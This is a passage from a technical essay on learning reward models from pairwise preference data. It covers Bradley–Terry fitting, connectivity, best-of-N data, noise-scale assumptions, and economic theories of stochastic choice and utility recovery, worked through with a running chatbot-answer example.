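The fit can also fail for groups of options. Following earlier work by Lester Ford, Hunter (2004) describes two ways this can happen in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. If nobody compared an option from one group with an option from another, the data can't determine the gap between the groups' scores, so it can take any value. If people did compare the groups but an option from the first group won every time, the gap grows without limit. Neither failure can occur if, however we divide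 the options into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. Maystre and Grossglauser explain in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett-Luce Models Supplementary Material* that the log-likelihood is then strictly concave once the constant is fixed, so there is exactly one best set of scores.

Chatbot data can fail this condition badly. If each answer appears in only one comparison, a model that stores a separate score for each answer would put every winner infinitely far above its loser. Linear models and neural networks avoid some of this problem because different answers share parameters. But if such a model can rank all its training pairs correctly, doubling its scores still lowers the loss, so the scores grow without limit unless developers add a penalty or stop training early. The size of the gaps between scores then depends on the developers' settings.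 If the user chooses A over C in all 100 comparisons and the penalty is half the squared gap, the best gap is 3.4. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the same choices give a gap of 5.2.

### What the fit converges to

With unlimited data and a unique best fit, the scores settle down, but to what? The usual analysis assumes that true Bradley–Terry scores exist and shows that fitting recovers them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. For a given prompt, let m(y, y′) be the share of its records in which y won and y′ lost. The probability that y wins, given that the pair appears, is

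$$\omega(y, y') = \frac{m(y, y')}{m(y, y') + m(y', y)}.$$

These choice probabilities have a Bradley–Terry form if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{m(y, y')}{m(y', y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

The score is then log h. When people compare every pair, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. The running example nearly satisfies this, since 2.70 × 7.33 = 19.8 and the observed odds are 19. Cyclic choices, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, violate it, and a later section covers them.

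One way to guarantee the condition is to draw the winner and the loser independently for each prompt, from distributions p₊ and p₋. The ratio above then factorises, and the score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

Conversely, if the choice probabilities have a Bradley–Terry form, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities, but the winners and losers in the actual dataset need not be independent. In the running example they are not, because independent draws would sometimes pair A with itself, and the user never compared A with itself.

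This formula shows that a good fit is weak evidence about utility. Suppose a developer takes winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one, without asking anyone which answers they prefer. The strong model produces A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the weak one 10%, 30% and 60%. The data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores of 1.79, 0 and −1.79. B, the answer "I don't know", scores exactly halfway between A and C because both models produce it equally often, whatever any user thinks of it.

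When the choice probabilities do not have a Bradley–Terry form, the fit converges to the nearest ones that do. The proof groups the two possible orders of each pair. If a pair makes up a share q of all comparisons, y wins a fraction ω of them, and the model predicts p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), then the pair contributes

$$q\,\big[-\omega \log p - (1-\omega)\log(1-p)\big] = q\,\big[H(\omega) + D_{KL}(\omega \,\|\, p)\big]$$

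to the average loss. H(ω) measures how unpredictable the person's choices are and does not depend on the scores. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if p = ω and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

The weights can greatly affect the fitted scores. Suppose a user ranks A above B above C and makes a mistake 27% of the time on every pair. The odds are then 2.7 for every pair, so the odds of A over C are not the product of the other two, and no scores fit perfectly. If all pairs are equally common, the best scores place B halfway between C and A. B moves to about a sixth of the way up from C if B and C are compared a tenth as often as the other pairs, and to about five sixths if A and B are the rare pair instead. The user's behaviour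 is identical in all three cases, and more data would not remove the differences between the scores.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the prediction on artificial data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them exactly, but kept the scores that came closest the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those scores for both the original and the altered data. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data.

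### Margin and connectivity

With finite data, Pukdee and colleagues relate the share of test pairs that a model ranks correctly to two quantities. The margin of a pair is the true difference between its scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the model gets the order right. Connectivity describes how well the training pairs constrain the differences that matter in testing:

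$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g}\ \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over the training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the test answers}}.$$

Here f and g are any two different score functions that the model could learn, and Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to the two answers in a pair. The connectivity λ is low if two functions can nearly agree on all training pairs and still disagree widely on the answers used for testing. For a table and evenly weighted test answers, λ is the number of options times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how hard the graph is to cut in two. If people compare A, B and C equally often, λ is 3. If 99% of comparisons are between A and C and the other 1% are between A and B, λ drops to 0.045. If B never appears, λ is 0. The paper's bound on the squared error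 in score differences is inversely proportional to λ.

In an experiment with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins. Accuracy improved, especially when there were few comparisons. This is useful to a developer who only wants the order, but it works by discarding the sizes of the differences. In a second experiment, they varied how good the losing items were. Losers that were very easy or very hard to beat led to low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not always bring high accuracy.

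They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity did worst, which is consistent with the theory. But there were only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so part of the difference may come from how closely each dataset's annotators agreed with that model.

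### Best-of-N data

Developers often build pairs by generating N answers to a prompt, having a person or an AI judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge never makes a mistake. The simplest case pairs the best of N answers with a fresh answer from the same language model. Winner and loser are then independent, so the score is again a log ratio:

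$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best of } N}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where P_base is the language model's own distribution over answers. These scores always rank the answers correctly. Their spacing, however, depends only on N, on P_base and on the order of the answers.

If N = 2 and the language model produces A, B and C equally often, the best of two is A with probability 5/9, B with 3/9 and C with 1/9. The resulting scores are 1.61, 1.10 and 0, which put B 68% of the way from C to A. That figure rises to 87% if the model produces C, the wrong answer, 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. It falls to 44% if the model produces A, the correct answer, 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. The user's own utilities put B at 33%, but the calculation uses only the user's ranking of the answers, so a user with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 would produce the same three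 sets of scores.

In practice, developers usually take the loser from the same N answers, either at random or by choosing the worst. The better answer in a pair then wins every time that pair appears, so without a limit on the scores, the gaps between them grow forever, as they do for a perfectly consistent user. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores must stay within a fixed bound, the fit approaches the corresponding fit for independent losers as N grows. But the gaps in the exact formula grow in proportion to N, so any fixed bound rules out the exact scores once N is large enough.

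Generating more answers per prompt (a larger N) widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because answers in the middle of the range appear in fewer comparisons. If the language model produces A, B and C equally often and developers pair the best answer with the worst, B appears in two thirds of the usable pairs at N = 2 but only 8% at N = 8. In experiments on artificial data with independent losers, large N was better when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and answers from a Llama model, small N never became more accurate than large N. There, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but required generating twice as many answers.

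## When does the fitted reward rank gambles correctly?

The user in the running example values A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, but the Bradley–Terry fit to that user's choices gave about 3, 2 and 0. The fitted scores have the right order but the wrong spacing, so they misrank some gambles.

Error-free choices between sure outcomes reveal only the order of the outcomes, so the spacing of the fitted scores comes entirely from mistakes. The fitting procedure treats a rarer mistake as a sign of a larger difference in utility. The scores rank gambles correctly if the frequency of people's mistakes depends on utility differences in the way the procedure assumes.

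### The common-noise assumption

The exact assumption is as follows. There is one increasing link function F, with F(−z) = 1 − F(z), and one noise scale s, such that for every pair of outcomes i and j

$$P(i \succ j) = F\!\left(\frac{u(i)-u(j)}{s}\right),$$

where u is the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The Bradley–Terry model adds that F is logistic. If all this holds and the comparisons connect all the outcomes, unlimited data give scores of u/s plus a constant. These are the person's own utilities on another scale, so they rank every lottery as the person does.

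The weak point is the single noise scale. Suppose each pair has its own scale, s_ij. Take any scores r that put the outcomes in the same order as u, and let

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u(i)-u(j)}{r(i)-r(j)}.$$

The log-odds of choosing i over j are then [u(i) − u(j)]/s_ij = r(i) − r(j), so a Bradley–Terry model with scores r fits the person's choice probabilities exactly. This works for any number of outcomes and any r that ranks them in the same order as u. If the noise scale can vary freely from pair to pair, choices between sure outcomes determine only the order of the utilities, even when people make mistakes.

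Some pairs of answers are harder to compare than others. If two answers are identical except for one wrong date, a reader who knows the date will nearly always pick the right one, even if the date hardly matters. The same reader may waver between two long essays of very different value. He and Natenzon (2024) model such differences by letting each observable attribute affect how strongly people differentiate between options. They split this differentiation into a vertical part (one option is better) and a horizontal part (the options are of different kinds), and prove that binary choices identify both. Such a result needs a formula that relates the difficulty of a pair to its attributes, because if every pair had its own free noise scale, there would be more unknowns than choice rates.

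### Debreu's conditions

A developer can drop the logistic formula and ask only that choice rates behave like utility differences. This means that there is a function u such that, for any four options,

$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d),$$

where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. The economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions for this in 1958 in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak restate them in a report of the same year, *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*:

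- If people choose b over a with probability at least q, and c over a with probability at most q, there is some option d that they choose over a with probability exactly q.
- If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition. It holds for utility differences because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).
- P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z).

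If these conditions hold and every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the function u exists and is unique up to origin and unit. The choice rates determine the shape of the link function, so it does not have to be assumed.

The first condition requires a rich supply of options, and three outcomes are too few. With only A, B and C, the choice rates yield only inequalities. The user chooses A over C 95% of the time, B over C 88% and A over B 73%, so the step from C up to B must be larger than the step from B up to A, which puts B in the upper half of the range. B's true position is one third of the way up, so no model that uses the same link function for every pair, logistic or otherwise, can recover it from these rates.

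The requirement that no choice be certain matters too. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and thousands of dollars over nothing. Without this requirement, the definition would make the two differences in utility equal.

Even when Debreu's conditions hold, the resulting utility may not predict choices between gambles. The conditions concern how reliably people tell options apart, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utility concerns the odds at which a person would trade a sure outcome for a risky one. A person could be very good at telling B from C and still think the difference hardly matters. The conditions allow this because they don't involve probabilities of outcomes.

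Davidson and Marschak supply the missing link for even-chance gambles. Write ab for a gamble that gives a or b with equal chances. Their midpoint condition requires

$$P(a, ab) = P(ab, b),$$

so people must choose a over the gamble exactly as often as they choose the gamble over b. If u represents the choice rates, this is equivalent to u(ab) = ½u(a) + ½u(b), the expected-utility formula for a coin flip. It is a separate claim about behaviour, and checking it requires asking people about gambles.

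### A perfect fit that misranks a gamble

The running example satisfies Debreu's quadruple condition and fails the midpoint condition. The noise scale differs between pairs:

| Choice | True utility difference | Noise scale | Log-odds | Choice rate | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| A over C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% | 3 |

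Perhaps wrong answers contain obvious errors, while confirming a correct answer takes work. The user would then rarely choose C over B but would often choose B over A, even though the difference between A and B matters much more to the user than the difference between B and C.

A Bradley–Terry model with scores of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C produces exactly these choice rates, so more comparisons of the three would not reveal a problem. But the model scores a sure B at 2 and a coin flip between A and C at 1.5, while the user values them at 1 and 1.5, so the model ranks the two options in the wrong order.

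Asking one question about the gamble can reveal the error. If the noise scale for this question is 1, the user takes the coin flip with probability σ(1.5 − 1) = 62%, but the fitted model predicts σ(1.5 − 2) = 38%. Over 100 independent answers, the gap between these probabilities is about five standard errors.

The 62% depends on the assumed noise scale of 1, but which option the user chooses more often does not. At any noise scale, and under any symmetric link function, a person whose choices follow expected utility plus noise takes the better gamble more than half the time. The developer therefore only needs to find the chance of A at which the user takes the gamble half the time. That chance equals B's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1/3 for this user, but the fitted scores imply 2/3.

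Davidson and Marschak prove a general version of this test. Under a slightly stronger condition than the midpoint condition, P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when people choose the gamble ad over the gamble bc at least half the time. If a and d are both B, b is C, and c is A, then ad is a sure B and bc is the coin flip between A and C. Since the user chooses B over C more often than A over B, the user should choose the sure B at least half the time. The user chooses it 38% of the time, so the utility inferred from choice rates does not predict the user's choice between a sure B and the coin flip.

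Estimating such rates by repeating a question is hard because the results may partly measure memory. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak found that people offered the same pair of wagers again almost always made the same choice, apparently because they remembered it. In the main experiment, 17 Stanford students each made 319 choices between wagers for small amounts of money, and nobody saw the same pair twice.

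The noise in the running example has to depend on the pair. If each outcome carried its own random error, with the same distribution in every comparison, the error in comparing A with B would be the sum of the errors in comparing A with C and C with B. Its standard deviation could then be at most the sum of the other two, but in the example it is 2 and the other two add up to 1.5. Errors that belong to the outcomes, as in Thurstone's full model with unequal spreads and correlation, can still cause a milder form of the same failure. Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 1.54 for A against B, 0.59 for B against C, and 1 for A against C. A user with utilities 3, 1 and 0 then makes the same choices as one with utilities of about 3, 1.7 and 0 and a common noise scale. Those scores also rank a sure B above the coin flip.

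### Is there a true spacing to recover?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a numerical reward exists, beyond an ordering of answers, when it can be accessed only through pairwise comparisons. They write that most empirical work assumes the Bradley–Terry model for practical purposes. They propose judging a policy by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats one from a reference model, with ties counting half.

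Their doubt is justified for data on sure outcomes, because the noise scales are free. But if a person's choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the spacing between utilities determines which gambles the person accepts, so it has a definite meaning.

Win rates also need the right spacing between utilities to rank gambles correctly. A policy's win rate is the average chance that its answers beat the reference, so it ranks gambles by expected utility, with each answer's chance of winning as its utility. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, their chances of winning are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and the coin flip between A and C ties with a sure B. If it gives wrong answers (C) 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the chances are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, and the sure B wins. If it gives correct answers (A) 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the chances are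 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, and the coin flip wins. The ranking changes with the reference model even though the user's attitude to wrong answers stays the same. This does not affect choosing the best of several finished answers, because only their order matters.

### A wrong link function does less damage

Now suppose the noise scale is the same for every pair, but the developer uses the wrong link. If a user chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, the logistic link gives score differences of 0.41 and 4.60. B is then 4.60/5.00 = 0.92 of the way from C to A. The normal link gives differences of 0.25 and 2.33, which put B at 0.90.

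A developer who picks the wrong one of these two links will misrank B only against guesses whose chance of being right is between 90% and 92%. The error is also hard to detect from choices between A and C alone. The logistic model predicts that the user will choose A 99.3% of the time and the normal model predicts 99.5%, so telling them apart would take thousands of comparisons. The links differ most on very rare mistakes, so pairs that people almost always get right are unreliable for measuring spacing.

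By contrast, unequal noise scales moved B from 0.33 to 0.67.

### Fitting utilities to choices between gambles

Chen and Liu fit utilities directly to choices between lotteries. In their model, the person adds an independent Gumbel error of scale σ to each lottery's expected utility and picks the lottery with the higher total. As with sure outcomes, the log-odds of choosing one lottery over another then equal the difference in expected utility divided by σ.

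The outcomes in their paper are amounts of money between zero and some maximum. They set the utility of zero to 0 and the utility of the maximum to 1. They also require utility to rise with money, but ever more slowly (which makes the person risk-averse) and never faster than a set rate.

The unknowns are a whole utility function and a noise scale, but the likelihood depends on the function only at the amounts that occur in some lottery. Chen and Liu show that straight lines between those points lose nothing. This leaves a finite list of utilities, each divided by the unknown σ, and that division makes the problem awkward to solve. They therefore fit the ratios ᾱ_j = u(j)/σ directly, along with γ = 1/σ. For comparison k, let p_j^k be the chance of outcome j in the first lottery minus its chance in the second, and let Z_k be 1 if the person chose the first lottery and −1 otherwise. The problem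 becomes

$$\max_{\bar\alpha,\,\gamma}\; -\sum_k \log\Big[1+\exp\Big(-Z_k\sum_j p_j^k\,\bar\alpha_j\Big)\Big],$$

subject to linear constraints on ᾱ and γ. This is a convex program, so standard software can find the global optimum. Dividing each ᾱ_j by γ then gives the utilities.

In the running example, set the utilities of C and A to 0 and 1. The log-odds of choosing a guess with chance p of being right over a sure B are

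$$\frac{p-u(B)}{\sigma} = \gamma p - \bar\alpha_B.$$

If the user answers such questions with a noise scale of 1 on the original scale from 0 to 3, then γ = 3 and ᾱ_B = 1. The log-odds form a straight line in p that crosses zero at p = 1/3, the utility of B. Choices between B and guesses with different values of p are enough to find this line.

The solution is unique if γ is positive and the vectors of probability differences span every direction in which the utilities can vary. Comparisons between sure outcomes can meet the spanning condition on their own, because A against B and B against C already give two independent vectors. If the developer asks only about sure outcomes, Chen and Liu's method, without the constraints that are specific to money, reproduces the Bradley–Terry fit and its mistake. The method still assumes one noise scale for all questions, but questions about gambles help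 because their answers can show that this assumption is wrong.

For example, suppose developers collect equally many answers to four questions: the three sure pairs and the coin flip against B. With unlimited data, the best fit puts B at 0.52 of the way from C to A, between the true 0.33 and the earlier 0.67. The fitted model predicts that the user takes the coin flip 49% of the time (the true rate is 62%) and chooses A over B 80% of the time (the true rate is 73%). It still wrongly ranks B slightly above the coin flip, but developers can see from the poor fit that they should change the noise model. Chen and Liu cite an earlier model by Buschena and Zilberman in which the size of the error varies from one decision problem to another.

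### What the fit test can detect

Chen and Liu also derive a test of whether any permitted utility function can explain the choices. If the best γ is 0, the estimated noise is infinite and the best available description of the person is a coin toss. They prove that this happens exactly when no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. The proof starts from γ = 0, where the model predicts 50% for every choice, and asks whether any small step away from it improves the likelihood. The improvement is proportional to

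$$\sum_k \big[EU(\text{chosen lottery } k) - EU(\text{rejected lottery } k)\big].$$

Since the problem is concave, if no small step helps, no large step does.

This test is easy to pass because it depends only on the total advantage. Suppose a user chooses a 50% guess over B ten times, B over a 60% guess ten times, and A over C ten times. A utility function agrees with the first set of choices only if u(B) is at most 0.5, and with the second only if u(B) is at least 0.6, so no utility function agrees with all of them. But the total advantage is 10(0.5 − u(B)) + 10(u(B) − 0.6) + 10 = 9 for any value of u(B). The data pass the test because the easy choices between A and C add 10 to the total.

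The test can also reject a person who follows expected utility. Suppose someone enjoys risk and always takes an even chance of $0 or $100 over a sure $50. If the permitted functions must be risk-averse, the utility of $50 is at least halfway between those of $0 and $100, so the gamble can never have the higher expected utility, and the procedure reports that no utility function fits. Allowing risk-loving functions solves the problem. Chen and Liu give versions of the program without some or all of the constraints. A developer would need one of those for chatbot answers, which are not amounts of money. In their simulations, the constraints make estimation more efficient when the person satisfies them. Chen and Liu also bound the error from a finite number of choices.

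### Randomness in the utility function

Additive noise is not the only way to combine expected utility with inconsistent choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, place the randomness in the utility function itself. Each time the person chooses, they draw a utility function at random and pick the lottery with the highest expected utility under it. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that choice probabilities have this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

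- Mixture continuity: choice probabilities change continuously as lotteries are mixed in different proportions.
- Monotonicity: adding a lottery to the menu never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.
- Extremeness: people never choose a lottery that is not an extreme point of the menu, such as a mixture of two others on offer.
- Linearity: mixing every lottery on the menu with the same other lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is the independence axiom for random choice.

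Additive Gumbel noise violates the last two. Suppose a user can choose a sure A, a sure C or a coin flip between them. Any utility function that assigns A and C different values ranks one of them above the coin flip, so random expected utility predicts that the user never chooses the coin flip. But if A has utility 3, C has utility 0 and the coin flip has utility 1.5, a user with Gumbel noise of scale 1 chooses the coin flip 18% of the time.

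The earlier example of a fault that turns half of all responses into wrong answers also illustrates linearity. The fault halves the difference in expected utility between guessing and "I don't know", from 0.5 to 0.25. Under additive noise, the probability of choosing to guess falls from 62% to 56%. Under random expected utility it stays at 62%, because the fault doesn't change how any utility function the user might draw ranks the two options.

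Mistakes about sure outcomes also mean different things under the two models. If the user chooses C over A 5% of the time, random expected utility implies that the user actually prefers wrong answers that often. That is hard to believe of one person who misread an answer, though it could describe disagreement within a group. The 73% of choices that favour A over B show how often the user draws a utility function with A above B, but not how far above. Under this model, too, the spacing between utilities has to be inferred from choices between gambles.

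### Risk aversion under additive noise

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, raise an objection to additive noise that applies even when people choose between gambles. In their example, a risky option pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, and a safe option pays $5. They use a standard family of utility functions for money,

$$u_\omega(m) = \frac{m^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega},$$

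in which a higher ω means more aversion to risk (at ω = 1 the function is log m). A person with ω below about 0.19 prefers the risky option, and everyone more cautious prefers the safe one. So the probability of choosing the risky option should fall as ω rises.

With logistic noise of scale 1, the predicted probability of gambling falls from 87% at ω = 0 to a minimum of 22% near ω = 0.75, then rises to 33% at ω = 2 and 39% at ω = 3. The model therefore predicts that very cautious people gamble more often than moderately cautious ones. This happens because a high ω brings the utilities of all amounts above $1 close together. The safe option remains better, but the difference shrinks relative to the noise, so the predicted probability approaches 50%.

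Apesteguia and Ballester show that additive-noise models using this family, or another common one, behave this way for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. Two levels of risk aversion can then produce the same choice rate, and there is a limit to how much caution can be inferred from choices between a given pair of gambles. In the example, someone who takes the risky option 33% of the time could have an ω of 2 or an ω well below 0.75.

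They recommend adding the noise to ω instead. The person's risk aversion then varies from choice to choice, as in a one-parameter version of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, and more cautious people always gamble less often. They fitted both models to choices by 253 people from an earlier experiment. The average estimate of ω was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with random risk aversion. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. These differences have the direction and pattern that their theory predicts, although the participants' true risk aversion is unknown. A drawback for reward models is that variation in risk aversion alone cannot explain plain mistakes, such as choosing a smaller sure amount over a larger one.

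Other economists have defended additive noise. Conte and Hey, in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, conclude that it does not have the drawbacks Apesteguia and Ballester describe. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, call some of the criticism "extremely valid" but argue that the critics require monotonicity in decisions where that requirement is doubtful. They construct additive-noise models that always satisfy a weaker version of monotonicity. For one common family of utility functions, such a model adds the noise to a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the person likes exactly as much as the gamble. In the $5 example, the safe option is worth $5 to everybody, and the risky option's certainty equivalent falls steadily as caution increases, so the probability of choosing the risky option falls too.

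The objection matters less to a developer who is learning one person's utilities than to an economist who compares people. With additive noise, a person with any given utility function still chooses the better gamble more than half the time, so the noise doesn't change the point at which they switch from B to a guess. Problems arise when a developer assumes the same noise scale for people with different utility functions, because the meaning of that scale depends on the unit of utility.

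Fixing C at 0 and A at 1 for every user removes the problem for choices between B and a guess, because a more cautious user has a higher utility for B and so always guesses less often. The problem remains for some other gambles. Suppose D is a partly correct answer, better than B and worse than A, and a user dreads wrong answers so much that B, D and A all have utilities close to 1. The model predicts that this user will choose almost at random between a sure D and a coin flip between A and B, while a less cautious user may clearly prefer D. Apesteguia and Ballester would count that as a failure of the model, but a person who cares only about avoiding wrong answers might well choose carelessly when neither option can produce one.

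## What can be guaranteed without a model of the noise?

The methods in the last two sections rely on formulas for how people make mistakes. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) makes a much weaker assumption: when a person strictly prefers one option to another, they choose it more than half the time. The error rate may be 1% for one pair and 49% for another, and it need not depend on utility differences. The user in the running example satisfies this assumption, even though the noise scale differs between pairs and causes the Bradley–Terry fit to get the spacing wrong.

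The assumption does rule out systematic mistakes. Suppose a user wants correct answers but is usually persuaded to choose a confident wrong answer over a correct one. Collecting more of this user's choices will not reveal the problem.

### The least-contradicted preference

In the statistical version of their model, the experimenter draws pairs of options at random and the person chooses one from each. The experimenter specifies a class of preferences that the person might have, such as all expected-utility preferences. The estimate is the preference in that class that contradicts the fewest choices. If the person chose x_k over y_k in question k, it minimises

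$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{k : x_k \not\succsim y_k\}.$$

Computing this number requires no knowledge of the error rates or of how the experimenter drew the pairs.

If utilities in the running example are scaled so that A (a correct answer) has utility 1 and C (a wrong answer) has utility 0, then B ("I don't know") has utility 1/3. A developer repeatedly asks the user to choose between B for certain and a guess whose chance of being right is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each time. B's utility is the chance at which the user switches from B to the guess, so learning it means locating a threshold.

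Suppose the user never makes a mistake. The threshold must lie between the highest chance at which the user chose B and the lowest chance at which the user chose the guess. After 100 questions, each of these is about 0.01 from 1/3 on average, so the interval is about 0.02 long. Its midpoint is off by about 0.005 on average. (A developer who chooses each chance in the light of earlier answers can do much better, as a later section explains.)

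Suppose the user chooses the worse option a quarter of the time, however close the options are. Usually no threshold fits every answer. If we move the threshold away from its true value of 1/3, each question it passes adds a contradiction with probability 3/4 and removes one with probability 1/4. On average, contradictions therefore rise by one for every two questions passed, so the threshold with the fewest contradictions is usually only a few questions away from the true one.

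The method cannot find the threshold from comparisons between sure outcomes. In the 300 such choices used earlier, the user chose B over A 27 times, C over B 12 times and C over A 5 times. Any utilities that rank A above B above C contradict exactly these 44 choices, so (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) tie. The developer therefore has to ask the user about gambles.

### Which preferences the class must exclude

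A choice of x over y shows only that the person likes x at least as much as y. Total indifference is therefore consistent with any choice, just as a reward model that scores everything 0 passed the "fit" condition in Li's definitions.

Chambers and colleagues exclude it by requiring preferences to be locally strict: whenever x ≽ y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, with x′ ≻ y′. Ties are allowed, but an arbitrarily small change must be able to break them. For example, the user is indifferent between B and a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right, but prefers to B a guess with a 34% chance.

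The class must also be closed, which means that if a sequence of preferences in the class converges, its limit is in the class too. (Preferences converge if the set of pairs with x ≽ y approaches the corresponding set for the limit.) Chambers and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, which we can read as a guess's chance of being right, and suppose the person prefers higher numbers. The experimenter allows every locally strict preference and never happens to ask about 0 itself. Consider the utility function

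$$u_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1-kx & \text{if } x \le 1/k,\\[2pt] \dfrac{kx-1}{k-1} & \text{if } x > 1/k,\end{cases}$$

which falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 1. If the lowest chance in any question so far is 0.02, then u₅₀ fits every choice, because it increases from 0.02 onwards. Yet it ranks a guess that is certainly wrong as highly as one that is certainly right. Further questions may include lower chances, but a larger k will fit those as well. In the limit, the fitted preference ranks all the other chances correctly but is indifferent between 0 and every one of them. This limit is not locally strict, so the class is not closed.

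Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) give an example of a much worse failure in *Supplement to “Recovering Preferences from Finite Data”*. They construct a utility function that fits every choice between the tested options but rises to 1 and falls to −1 between each neighbouring pair. As the tested options become denser, these fitted preferences converge to total indifference, whatever the person's true preference is. In the same setting, only one preference in the class fits the complete infinite set of choices. Identification from unlimited data therefore does not guarantee that estimates from finite data approach the true preference.

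### Convergence with and without mistakes

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper covers people who never make mistakes. It assumes that the class of preferences is closed and locally strict, that the tested options come arbitrarily close to every option, and that the experimenter eventually compares every pair of tested options. The set of options must also meet a technical condition, which lotteries satisfy. If at every stage some preference in the class fits the choices, the experimenter's estimates converge to a single preference in the class, whichever fitting preference the experimenter picks at each stage. If the person chooses according to a preference in the class, the estimates converge to that preference.

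Local strictness matters because two different locally strict preferences always disagree about a whole region of pairs. The experimenter eventually asks about a pair in that region, and the answer rules out one of the two preferences.

Theorem 2 allows mistakes. The experimenter now draws options independently from a distribution with full support, so every region of options has some chance of being drawn, and exact ties must have probability zero. The least-contradicted preference then converges in probability to the true one. To see why, let q(x, y) be the probability that the person chooses x over y, and let μ(≽) be the probability that a preference ≽ agrees with the person's choice on a random pair. For the true preference ≽\* and any rival ≽ in the class,

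$$\mu(\succsim^*) - \mu(\succsim) = \int_{x \succ^* y,\ y \succ x} \big[q(x,y) - q(y,x)\big]\, d\lambda(x,y),$$

where λ is the distribution of the pairs. The integral covers the pairs on which the two preferences disagree. On each of them the person is more likely to choose the truly preferred option, so the bracket is positive. Local strictness and full support ensure that such pairs come up with positive probability. The true preference therefore has the highest expected agreement. Closedness makes the class compact, and this ensures that the observed agreement rates approach the expected ones for all preferences in the class at once.

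### How flexible is the class?

How many comparisons are enough depends partly on how flexible the class is, and Theorem 2 does not give the number. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of questions that can be chosen so that every possible combination of answers fits some preference in the class. In the threshold example it is 1, because either answer to a single question fits some threshold, but with any two questions some combination of answers fits none. For example, no threshold fits a person who chooses a 25% guess over B and B over a 50% guess.

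In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) calculate the VC dimension of three theories of choice under uncertainty. A person chooses between options whose payoffs depend on which of several states of the world occurs. The payoffs are already in units of utility, so only the person's beliefs about the states are unknown. Under expected utility, the person assigns a probability to each state. Under Choquet expected utility, the weight given to two events together need not equal the sum of their separate weights. Under max–min expected utility, the person judges each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions.

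| Theory | VC dimension | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The number of states | Yes |
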